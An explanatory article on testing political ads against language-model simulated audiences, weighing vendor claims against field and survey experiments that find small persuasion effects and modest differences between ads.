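# How much testing messages on simulated audiences adds to persuasion

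## What it means to optimize messages on a simulated public

Message optimization means producing many versions of a message, scoring them, and keeping or improving the best. Political campaigns and advertisers have done this for decades with focus groups, surveys and trial runs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make it possible without asking real people. A model can answer a question in the character of a retired farmer or a first-time voter, and a few hundred or thousand such characters, usually with demographic profiles, make up a simulated public. In political campaigning, practitioners call these characters "synthetic voters." The sender can test any number of drafts on the simulated public and then send real people only the one that scored best.

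### One campaign, 100 draft ads

A campaign might have 100 draft ads and the money to run only one. A language model can now write that many drafts in minutes, but they need to differ in substance (the issue, the tone, who is speaking), because there is no meaningful choice among near-copies.

The campaign then builds its respondents. A profile can be a single line, such as "a 44-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes in most elections." Getting the mix of profiles right takes more work. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), Morris, Leff and Enns drew 1,000 profiles per state from a table that divides the electorate into 21 million combinations of traits, which they had adjusted to fit the 2024 result and current figures on party identification. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), an experiment in which two language-model agents competed for a simulated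 audience, used only 20 profiles. Adding detail to each profile doesn't reliably improve predictions. In a test against data from a real Google Ads campaign, *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) found the smallest errors with a bare demographic label plus a hint, in words rather than numbers, that people tend to ignore banner ads. Richer descriptions could make the predictions worse. The test covered one campaign, so it gives only a reason not to assume that detail helps.

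Next, the model responds to every ad as each profile. With 1,000 profiles and 100 ads, that takes 100,000 queries, plus another 1,000 in which the model answers as each profile without seeing an ad. Simulation has an advantage over a survey because the model can respond to all 100 ads as the same profile, each time with no memory of the other 99.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, each simulated audience member read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one. The pick shows which message the profile prefers, but people can like an ad without changing their vote. Our campaign would do better to ask each profile how likely it is to vote for the candidate. It should also ask for probabilities rather than a single answer, because models tend to return the typical answer and lose the variety of real opinion. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, describes work on this problem by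 Nicole Meister and colleagues at Stanford. They got more human-like variation by asking a model to simulate 30 people's answers, or to state the likely distribution of answers, than by reading off the model's internal probabilities for each option.

The campaign then averages the answers for each ad and subtracts the average answer of the profiles that saw no ad. It ranks the 100 ads by the result and runs the top one.

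The campaign can also repeat the process by giving the best few ads and the profiles' complaints to a language model, asking for new versions and scoring those too. The simulated score will climb with each round. Some of the climb may be real improvement, but some will come from drafts that happen to fit the simulator's mistakes, such as a phrase that raises the simulated score but doesn't appeal to real people. The campaign can't tell the two apart from simulated results alone. A single round also favors ads that fit these mistakes, so its winner will usually do worse with real people than its score predicts, even when it is a good ad.

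The campaign could also get the scores without role-play. It could skip the profiles and ask the model to predict how far each ad would move American adults, which takes 100 queries instead of 100,000. Or it could use a grounded simulator, a model trained further on records of what audiences did, such as clicks, purchases or the results of past experiments. This approach draws on real reactions to real messages, but it requires having those records, and records of old ads may be a poor guide to a new issue.

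Some researchers use "grounding" more loosely. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, a paper on parties' use of simulated focus groups, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) apply it to any simulation that rests on data about real voters. A simulated electorate can be grounded in this sense because it matches the census exactly, even if it runs on an off-the-shelf model whose reactions to ads nobody has checked.

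### What fixes the gain

The campaign cares about a message's treatment effect, which is the difference in some outcome between people randomly assigned to see the message and those assigned not to. If support for the candidate is 50% among people who did not see an ad and 51% among those who did, the effect is one percentage point. Without random assignment, the people who saw the ad may differ from the rest in other ways, such as by watching more news.

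Researchers measure such effects in two settings. In a survey experiment, they recruit respondents, have them look at the message and question them immediately afterwards. In a field experiment, people come across the message in ordinary life, where they may scroll past it, hear the other side an hour later, or forget it before election day. A simulated profile that reads the whole ad and answers at once imitates the survey experiment, so even a flawless simulator of that kind would predict the message's effect in a survey rather than its effect in ordinary life.

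How much the campaign gains by sending the winner instead of an ordinary draft depends on how much the ads' true effects differ, how well the simulator ranks them, and how many ads there are. If all 100 ads would move voters by the same amount, choosing the winner gains nothing. The usual measure of how much the true effects differ is their standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical ad's effect is from the average.

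How well a simulator ranks messages is measured by a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the simulator's predictions rise exactly in step with the true effects. At 0, using them to choose messages is no better than choosing at random. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts every effect at ten times its true size can still rank perfectly. The correlation also depends on which messages are compared. A simulator that can tell a strong message on vaccines from a weak one on taxes may not be able to tell apart 100 ads for one candidate.

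The gain is proportional to spread times ranking accuracy, so halving either one halves the gain. More drafts also help, but with diminishing returns, so going from 10 to 100 adds more than going from 100 to 1,000. This somewhat weakens the technology's main selling point, which is that it can handle enormous numbers of drafts.

All of this measures the gain over an ordinary draft, which is the right comparison only for a campaign that would otherwise have tested nothing. The uplift from optimization is the extra persuasion it brings over what the same sender would have achieved without it, so the uplift shrinks when the sender's alternative is better.

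Most campaigns have staff or consultants who pick the ad. If they pick well, the simulator adds to persuasion only as much as it improves on their choices. That improvement could be very small. Miller reports that GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human experts did. The simulator would then save the experts' time and could score 10,000 drafts, which is more than they could read, but it would not choose better among the drafts they did read.

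A rich campaign can test on real people. This is the hardest baseline for a simulated public to beat, but the results are noisy. Suppose the campaign shows each of the 100 ads to 500 respondents. When support is near 50%, chance alone shifts the measured support in a group of 500 by about 2.2 points in either direction, so after paying 50,000 people the campaign still could not reliably separate two ads whose effects differ by one point. A simulated public can be made large enough to remove this sampling noise, but adding profiles doesn't reduce the model's own errors.

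A sender can also combine human and simulated tests. David Broska, a Stanford sociologist whom Miller interviewed, has developed a design that starts with a small human pilot, runs the same experiment on a model to see how well the results agree, and then combines them in a way that keeps the model's bias out of the estimate.

Ranking messages more accurately can still add little persuasion in absolute terms. If, hypothetically, the average ad moves voters by 0.1 percentage points in the field and the best of the 100 moves them by 0.2, a perfect simulator would make the campaign's advertising twice as persuasive but win over only one more voter in a thousand.

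### Synthetic voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms could buy all this off the shelf. The best-known vendor is Aaru, a New York start-up. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that its chatbots had come within 371 votes of the result in a Democratic congressional primary. *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Republican operatives were using Aaru to poll simulated voters, and that the platform can also test ads by predicting how voters may respond. They were also using MiroFish, which takes in polling data and news stories and forecasts how events might move opinion. Democrats were slower to adopt AI, and their national committee had barred staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini. The Republicans quoted by Axios praise the speed, price and realism of the simulated electorates, but the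 article doesn't report any measurement of whether ads chosen this way did better.

Smaller vendors advertise message testing more directly. Akashic offers "virtual voter panels" that score an ad, speech or post in under five minutes, compared with three to four weeks for a focus group. It warns that 67% of untested messages underperform, but that figure depends entirely on the benchmark. StatSocial says that political advisers, among others, use its "Digital Twins", which are simulated audiences built from behavioral data.

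Aaru bases its claim to accuracy on how well its simulations match real outcomes. In Roytburg (2026), *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, cofounder Ned Koh says the company trains its agents on what people do rather than what they tell surveys. According to the article, Aaru came within 2,000 votes of the count in New York's mayoral primary. Koh also cites a survey on inherited wealth by the accounting firm EY, in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager. Koh puts the true figure at 20% to 30%. About 40% of Aaru's simulated respondents said they would, which is closer than the human respondents' answer but still well above that range. Koh did not disclose how the system works.

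None of these claims is about ads, so even if all of them are right, they don't show that a simulator can pick the best one. Predicting a vote total requires estimating the level of support, while choosing an ad requires estimating how much support differs from one ad to another. A simulator that predicts the vote total exactly may still rank ads no better than chance. A simulator that overstates Republican support by the same amount with and without the ad can rank ads just as well as if it had no such bias, because the error cancels when the two results are compared.

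The failures of synthetic polls also tell us little about ad testing. Morris, Leff and Enns used OpenAI's GPT-6 to forecast 14 Senate races and froze the forecasts five weeks before the 2026 election. Their synthetic voters typically missed the margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. This is evidence against synthetic polls, though Verasight has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people.

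Their breakdown by type of voter is more useful to a campaign. The synthetic respondents were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Yet Pazzanese (2026), in *You like Ike*, reports that strategists at a Harvard event expect campaigns to want synthetic groups for testing messages on voters who shun politics or don't answer the phone. Morris, Leff and Enns found that synthetic respondents understated the gaps between demographic groups, while Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that they tend to exaggerate them. Either error could mislead a campaign that wants a different ad for each group.

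### When a party may rely on the result

Campaign professionals have doubts of their own. In a trade-press column, *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter argues that a synthetic respondent is a prediction about a voter and not a cheaper voter, and that the danger lies in answers that sound entirely reasonable. Novelli and colleagues turn that kind of worry into rules. They first ask what a focus group is for. If a party wants to learn how people make sense of politics by talking to each other, they rule out simulation as a substitute altogether. If it wants to compare messages, they allow simulation on terms that tighten with the stakes:

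| What hangs on the result | Examples | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Hypotheses, rough shortlists | Prompted profiles will do |
| Limited, reversible choices | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Profiles anchored in voter data, with a human check to correct assumptions |
| Costly errors that can spread | Paid media, targeting | A human check is mandatory, and live groups or experiments must back any decision to deploy |

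Under the scheme Novelli and colleagues propose, a campaign may use simulation to decide what to test next, but never what to send. Because running an ad counts as paid media, they forbid the plain procedure, in which the campaign ranks 100 drafts and sends the winner.

They illustrate this with an invented party that has three messages. The simulated swing voters rank message A first, B second and C far behind. Live groups then raise doubts about A that the simulation had missed, and respond most strongly to B, so the party builds its campaign on B. It uses the simulation again to rehearse an opponent's attacks, finds a weakness on cost, rewrites the message and tests it on people once more. The invented example is not evidence that simulations are accurate, but it shows how one can be useful without identifying the best message. Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4 predictions,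 argues similarly in Miller's article that trust in the model matters less when it only helps to choose what a human experiment will test.

The reasons behind the rules are stronger for some uses than for others. Novelli and colleagues point to models that agree too readily, drift out of character over a long discussion and drown out minority views. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that language models imitate average behavior well and outliers badly, and that outliers are often the people who shift everyone else's opinion. Much of this concerns conversation and applies less to a simulator that scores one ad at a time, where the case for a human check depends mainly on how serious a mistake would be. Another worry applies fully to ad testing. When a simulation costs almost nothing, a faction inside a party can rerun it until it gets the answer it wanted.

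They would prohibit some uses no matter how well the simulator works. A party should not simulate another party's voters to design attacks on that party, use synthetic voters to tune messages that keep targeted groups from voting, or refine disinformation on simulated focus groups. They concede that someone would have to enforce these bans, and that the same tools would work for all of these uses.

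## Field experiments on what real campaigns achieve

Field experiments in US general elections point to effects of about 0.1 percentage points, the same size as the average ad's effect in the made-up example. In the typical experiment, a real campaign does its usual work but leaves out a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare that group with the rest.

### Mail, phone calls and canvassing

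In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 existing studies in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of many studies' results, and ran nine studies of their own. For the meta-analysis, they tried to collect every public study, most of them randomized, that credibly isolated the effect of mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television or online ads on candidate choice. Where possible, they used the effect on voters the campaign reached rather than on everyone it tried to reach.

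Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that the data leave plausible, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman translate this into about one in 800 voters persuaded, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading, and say their best estimate is zero.

A conversation at the door seems the most likely kind of personal contact to work, but the existing studies of personal contact were imprecise. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran their own experiments with a national canvassing organization in 2015 and 2016. The organization first recruited voters for online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that the voters would not connect the questions with the canvassers. The canvassers then gave some of these voters a pitch for a candidate and others a placebo message, and follow-up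 surveys compared the two groups of people the canvassers had reached. In experiments that measured results in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pitch changed support for the candidate by about −0.25 points, give or take two points.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the fall voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and the party label settles the choice for most of them. If so, contact should work better early in the year, and in votes where no party label guides people. Their pooled results mostly fit:

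| Contact | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured again later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Only the ballot-measure result has an interval that excludes zero. The canvassers who had no detectable effect in the fall of 2016 had raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Philadelphia mayoral primary, so incompetence is a poor explanation for the null results.

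The evidence that early effects fade comes from a handful of studies that measured them more than once. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democrat by 5.9 points. By election day the difference among the same voters was −0.2 points, and the program had no detectable effect when the canvassers ran it again in the fall. Television ads for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas moved support by 5.4 points, but the effect was gone within a week. A campaign that chooses messages by a simulated audience's immediate answers is therefore selecting for an effect that may be gone by the time people vote.

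Three studies did find effects close to a general election, and in all three the campaign had worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and wrote to those who shared its view about the Republican incumbent's record on abortion, which moved their votes by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, an organization's canvassers left flyers attacking the governor over a law on transgender people's bathroom use. An experiment showed that Black voters moved toward the Democrat and white voters moved away, so the organization took many white voters off its list. It also used an earlier experiment to choose whom to canvass in Ohio, and the later canvassing seemed to help in the presidential race. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes, and the follow-ups in North Carolina and Ohio had no random assignment.

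If the two follow-ups are right, the campaign gained from testing on real people, but only by learning whom to talk to. A simulator that could predict the split in North Carolina would have made an expensive experiment unnecessary. However, both Verasight and Pew found synthetic respondents unreliable on differences between groups.

### Six weeks without political ads

Kalla and Broockman found little research on online advertising. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) has since tested its effects on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, in collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta paid for the research but could not block publication. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of a random subset of users with other ads. For another group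 on Facebook, it removed only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of known supporters. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

Allcott and colleagues compared nine main outcomes across the three treatments, which makes 27 comparisons. One or two of these should look significant by chance. Two did, but neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

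Some of these null results have narrow intervals, which exclude effects above 0.024 standard deviations on favorability toward Trump and above 0.043 on political knowledge, polarization, participation and the perceived legitimacy of the election. But hostility between the parties' supporters has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the study could have missed an effect on polarization as large as two years of that growth.

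For self-reported turnout, Allcott and colleagues rule out effects above about 0.7 percentage points. (They print the figure as 0.0069 percentage points, but they code turnout as 0 or 1, so it must mean 0.69 points.) Estimates from official voting records are less precise. Among party supporters on Facebook, the ads could have lowered turnout by as much as 3.2 points or raised it by as much as 1.3.

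The estimate for votes is even less precise. Allcott and colleagues count net votes, so a voter who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two. Among Facebook users who leaned toward a party, seeing the ads gave that party's candidate an estimated 2.0 extra net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. These ads cost about $1.39 per person, which implies 14 net votes per $1,000, with an upper limit of 30. The data also exclude more than 8.7 additional voters and more than $2,208 in additional donations per $1,000. If 14 were the true figure, Facebook ads would be more than twice as cost-effective as television, for which an earlier study implies about six votes per $1,000. The null result therefore leaves open whether the ads were a waste of money or a bargain. Under a narrower definition of which ads count as presidential, the estimate rises to 37 net votes per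 $1,000 and the upper limit to 77.

Only 26% of presidential ads were meant to persuade, while about 46% were meant to raise money. This suggests that the average Facebook user in the control group saw about 21 persuasive presidential ads in six weeks. Under the broader definition, 92% of the partisan presidential ads that Democrats saw were pro-Democratic, and 66% of those that Republicans saw were pro-Republican. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. The experiment is therefore a good test of what parties did on Facebook in the fall of 2020, but a weaker test of what they could have achieved by spending the money on persuading undecided voters.

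The participants were also volunteers. Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users, and Allcott and colleagues report that about 75,000 completed the baseline survey. The researchers drew the groups for this and several parallel experiments from those 75,000.

### Eight months of ads in five battleground states

The pollster Mark Mellman once compared field experiments on campaigns to giving one group a single potato chip and then checking its health, arguing that the doses are too small to show anything. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media ads against Trump and for Biden, and withheld them from a random group of voters from the start. The analysis covers about 1.7 million voters whom Acronym targeted and 288,000 whom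 it did not. Facebook could match only 60% of the targeted voters to accounts, but those people received an average of 754 ad impressions each.

The program's estimated effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect beyond a chosen size. The data ruled out effects larger than a third of a point in either direction.

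There is some evidence that the average effect of zero hides opposite effects on the two sides. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. The 0.7-point gap was barely significant (p = 0.036), and the researchers chose this way of dividing voters after seeing early-voting data. If taken at face value, these effects amount to roughly 3,600 votes among about a million leaners in five states, assuming every extra voter chose Biden and every voter who stayed home would have chosen Trump. Aggarwal and colleagues infer that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have swung that election through turnout.

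The study measured turnout because public records show who voted, but not for whom. If the ads led people to switch candidates, the study would have missed it.

The supplement to *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* reports that Acronym tested its ads on real people, on Facebook and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Acronym looked for the ads that did most to lower approval of Trump and raise approval of Biden, and used the results to guide its spending. Even with this testing, the campaign's effect on turnout was close to zero. The experiment cannot show what the testing added, because no group of voters received untested ads. But it is evidence against the idea that ordinary campaigns fail simply because they never test their ads.

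### AI agents that text voters

*Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used language models to hold text conversations with voters. Unlike the ads and mailings in these experiments, these agents can answer a voter's questions. They also record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that vendors train to sound like the candidate.

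Most of the public data on these agents is about replies. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells such texting, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. So between 0.5% and 2% of the people a campaign texts have a long conversation. If such a conversation raised support for the candidate by ten points among those who had one, which is a generous assumption, the average effect over everyone texted would be 0.05 to 0.2 points. That is close to Kalla and Broockman's estimate for ordinary contact. Shorter exchanges might add something, but a more persuasive agent can do little to persuade people who never reply.

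The agents may do better in races without party labels on the ballot. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that two organizations, Defend Our Courts and Convos, had an AI assistant text "undecided" voters in the state's 2026 Supreme Court election to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but we can't tell from that alone whether the texts helped. The ballot in that race has no party labels, so Kalla and Broockman's theory would predict that voters are easier to persuade. In North Carolina, their partner's flyers seemed to raise support for a candidate in a nonpartisan Supreme Court race by about nine points, with a standard error of four.

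There is also slight evidence that the sender matters more than the technology. In 2018 the makers of OutVote, an app for texting friends to urge them to vote, randomized part of their system. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* estimates that these texts raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among the people they reached, though the lower end of the interval is 1.2. Getting a friend to vote is a different task from changing how a stranger votes, which is what a campaign's bot would have to do.

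### What a null result rules out

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When support is near 50%, detecting a one-point effect with that power takes about 39,000 people in each of two groups. Halving the effect quadruples the sample needed, so an effect of 0.1 points takes about 3.9 million people in each group. Surveying people beforehand can cut these numbers several-fold, but they remain very large. Allcott and colleagues chose their Facebook sample to detect a change of 1.5 points in self-reported turnout, more than ten times Kalla and Broockman's estimate for the effect of a late contact on candidate choice.

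A finding of "no significant effect" therefore means little without its confidence interval. For the same reason, almost no campaign could learn from its own results whether a simulator had improved its ads. If the better ad wins one more voter in a thousand, neither the vendor nor the client will be able to detect the difference in the vote count.

Effects this small could still do harm in a very close election. Biden won Arizona in 2020 by about 10,500 votes out of 3.4 million, a margin of 0.3 points. Suppose Trump's campaign could have reached every voter there with a single late contact of average effect, while Biden's campaign changed nothing. Moving 0.13% of voters from Biden to Trump would have shifted the margin by twice that, or about 8,800 votes, slightly too few to change the result. If a simulator had doubled the effect, the contact would have changed the result. An effect at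 the top of Kalla and Broockman's interval would have done so without a simulator.

So a small effect can still be harmful. The Arizona example, though, assumes favorable conditions for the sender. Real campaigns don't reach everyone, their opponents use the same tools, and few states are that close. In a race that tight, many other things would also have been enough to change the result. The field experiments are evidence against the idea that a sender can move a general electorate by several points at will. A contest without party labels is a more worrying target, because the same improvement in a message would multiply an effect of perhaps three points.

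### The messages that campaigns did not send

Kalla and Broockman's estimate covers only the messages that campaigns chose to send, and they acknowledge that better ones may exist. Campaigns may write mediocre messages, which optimization could improve a lot, or voters in October of an election year may be nearly impossible to persuade with any message.

The experiments that varied the timing support the second reading. The same canvassing program worked in Ohio in August but failed in the fall, so something other than the quality of the pitch limited its effect. The best evidence against this reading is the Oregon mailing, which seems to have worked late in the race. It told carefully chosen voters a fact that many of them didn't know, but few campaigns have such a fact to reveal.

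Field experiments are much less informative about how much messages differ in their effects, and those differences limit the gain from choosing among messages. Across the 29 estimates for late contact in general elections, Kalla and Broockman found no more variation than chance would produce. But most of those estimates have intervals more than ten points wide, so a half-point difference between two messages could easily go unnoticed. Detecting such differences takes many messages and large samples, which researchers can afford far more easily in surveys.

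## Survey experiments on how much messages differ

In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid a company called Swayable to test their video ads on online respondents. The contracts let Swayable share the data with academics. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed every test of an ad for or against a candidate. That came to 146 experiments on 617 ads from 51 campaigns, with about 500,000 respondents.

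The complete archive matters because campaigns may hide embarrassing results or keep good ones from their opponents, and academics often don't write up null results. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which gains if testing looks worthwhile. The other four did the analysis and had permission to publish whatever they found, though Hewitt had worked for the company for part of 2020.

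### How much 617 ads differed

In each experiment, respondents watched either one of the campaign's ads or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Hewitt and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 100, so an effect of one point means the average stated likelihood rose by one percentage point. Converting the answers into votes for one side or the other gave similar results.

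The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the true effects were about 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points. The table gives the more exact estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. (For 2018, the text of the paper gives a spread of 1.5 and its table gives 1.42.)

| Election | Average effect (points) | Spread across all ads | Spread among ads in the same experiment |
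|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 (1.60 to 2.94) | 1.42 (0.90 to 1.99) | 1.26 (0.75 to 1.82) |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 (0.86 to 1.51) | 0.47 (0.00 to 0.85) | 0.37 (0.00 to 0.78) |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) | 0.33 (0.10 to 0.48) |

The measured effects varied much more than this, because chance adds to the differences between ads. In a random-effects meta-analysis, researchers use the sample sizes to calculate how much the estimates should vary by chance, and attribute the remaining variation to the ads. The calculation uses variances, which are squared standard deviations, because variances from independent sources add. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.6 points and chance alone would produce 1.5. The variance of the true effects is then 1.6² − 1.5² = 0.31, so their standard deviation is about 0.56 points. The method can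 estimate how much ads differ without establishing which ones are good.

Hewitt and colleagues also accounted for all the ads in an experiment being compared with the same placebo group. If members of that group happened to dislike the candidate, every ad in the experiment would look effective. As a check, they simulated data in which all ads were equally effective, and the method wrongly detected differences about 5% of the time, as it should.

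The last column of the table matters most to a campaign choosing among its own drafts. Some of the spread across all ads exists because some races are easier to influence than others, and a campaign can't gain from that by picking a different ad. This makes almost no difference in the presidential race. In the other 2020 races, the spread within experiments is smaller than the spread across all ads, and the data can't rule out that it is zero.

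Even the figures in this column may not apply to a set of drafts from a language model. Hewitt and colleagues could study only ads that campaigns had produced, so the worst ideas may be missing. Professionals with different styles made those ads, so a hundred drafts from one model could easily be more alike.

The 2018 figures also call for some caution, partly because that year's tests included some primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Respondents could also answer "no opinion" to some questions, and those who had seen the placebo did so more often, probably because they had never heard of the candidate. Leaving out the "no opinion" answers may distort the average effect, but it should matter less for comparisons between ads, since those answers were about equally common whichever ad people had watched.

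### Why another study found that ads hardly differ

An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict these results. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. They ran the tests in 29 separate weeks between March and election day, choosing the most prominent ads at the time and using a car insurance commercial as the placebo.

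The average ad moved vote choice by 0.7 points, close to the average for the 2020 presidential race, though the effect was not statistically significant in this smaller study. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as the candidates' own. People in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. Coppock and colleagues conclude that effectiveness does not vary greatly from person to person or from ad to ad, and question whether tailoring ads to particular audiences is worth its high cost.

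Both studies can be right. Coppock and colleagues tested whether the ads differed at all in their effect on vote choice, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), which is weak evidence that the ads were equally good. Their estimate of the spread is 2 points, larger than any of the three in the Swayable archive, but it is very rough because they had only 1,000 or 2,000 respondents a week, split among up to four groups. The presidential part of the archive alone has about nine times as many respondents.

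The two groups also asked different questions. Coppock and colleagues wanted to know whether a small average hides some ads with large effects. With a spread of 2 points, nearly all ads would have effects below 5 points, so they could reasonably answer no. Hewitt and colleagues (who include Coppock) wanted to know whether a campaign can do better by choosing among ads. If the average presidential ad has an effect of 0.85 points, an ad one standard deviation better has an effect of about 1.2 points, or 40% more. A difference of that size may be too small to matter to a theory of persuasion, but it can still be worth paying for if the ad will reach millions of people.

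Coppock and colleagues also showed some ads in more than one week and found no significant change in how well they worked. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed experiments in which researchers had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. This stability matters because no kind of testing would help much if rankings changed every few weeks.

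### Can anyone pick the good ads in advance?

If campaigns could recognize a good ad by looking at it, they wouldn't need to test ads on real or simulated audiences. Hewitt and colleagues collected many theories about what makes a good ad, drawing on the academic literature and Swayable's conversations with campaigners. They then had research assistants code the ads for features such as tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and production quality.

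Across 39 comparisons, only one ad feature had a significant effect in the same direction in every election where the researchers measured it. That feature was "pushiness", or how bluntly the ad told viewers what to think or do. In both 2020 categories, pushier ads were better at changing how favorably people saw the candidate, but not at changing how they planned to vote. The coders also agreed poorly on how pushy the ads were, so a campaign might struggle to use even this result.

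When Hewitt and colleagues put all their main hypotheses into one model, the ads' features explained between 0% and 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Features that explained 32% would be quite useful to a campaign that knew which ones mattered. But features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020, so a campaign would have learned which ones mattered only after the election. A grounded simulator trained on old ads could fail for the same reason.

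Political practitioners might still notice things that coders miss. To test this, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 short text messages from real advocacy groups and politicians. The messages covered 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and canceling student debt. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict how persuasive the messages were.

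Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated how well messages work in general, but after the researchers adjusted for that, practitioners had no meaningful advantage. People who described themselves as experts on the issue did no better, and neither did the most experienced. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than ten years and 91% had helped to develop messages. Democrats made up 72% of the group, so the result is weaker evidence about Republican consultants.

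Random error in the measurements may explain some of the poor performance. The survey produced 67,215 observations, at most about 390 per message, so the measured effects are noisy and even a perfect forecaster would have appeared to make mistakes. Still, if experience helped much, the experienced practitioners should have predicted more accurately than the others.

Experts do better in some other settings. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioral-science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople, though all of them overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better than academics at predicting which interventions would work best. But the study by Broockman and colleagues is the closest to what a campaign consultant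 does.

Consultants' instincts add little, so for a campaign that relies on them, a simulator's gain over an ordinary draft is a fair approximation of its uplift. But many campaigns now test their ads. Before the 2022 election, Swayable had tested ads in 20 of the 36 House races that the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates elections, called toss-ups, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. It had also tested ads in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022, and it has competitors. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, a post on the company's site, Packer reports that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of battleground congressional campaigns in 2025. In the races where a few thousand votes are most likely to matter, a simulated public would often replace or supplement tests on real people, so its uplift would be smaller.

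### What testing is worth to a campaign

Hewitt and colleagues also simulated how much a typical Senate campaign should spend on testing. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to produce, each survey respondent costs $2.50, and untested advertising wins one net vote for every $200, an estimate from earlier research on television. They set the spread of effects at 0.51 times the average effect, the average ratio in their data.

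For each budget, the researchers tried different numbers of ads and respondents, simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination. In each simulation, the campaign aired the ad that tested best, and the researchers counted the votes that the ad's true effect would bring. Producing more ads and testing them on more people helps a campaign find a better ad, but leaves less money to air it.

With a spread of 0.51, the best share of the media budget to spend on testing was about 10% to 13%. The best share was zero if ads hardly differed, and 13% to 17% if the spread was about as large as the average effect.

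Rich campaigns gained the most. Testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million won through untested advertising, an increase of 32%. For a campaign with $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to 25,000, an increase of 61%. Finding a good ad costs the same whether a campaign shows it to a hundred thousand people or ten million, so a large campaign can afford a more thorough search and gains more from the ad it finds. Hewitt and colleagues infer that experiments increase the influence of money in elections.

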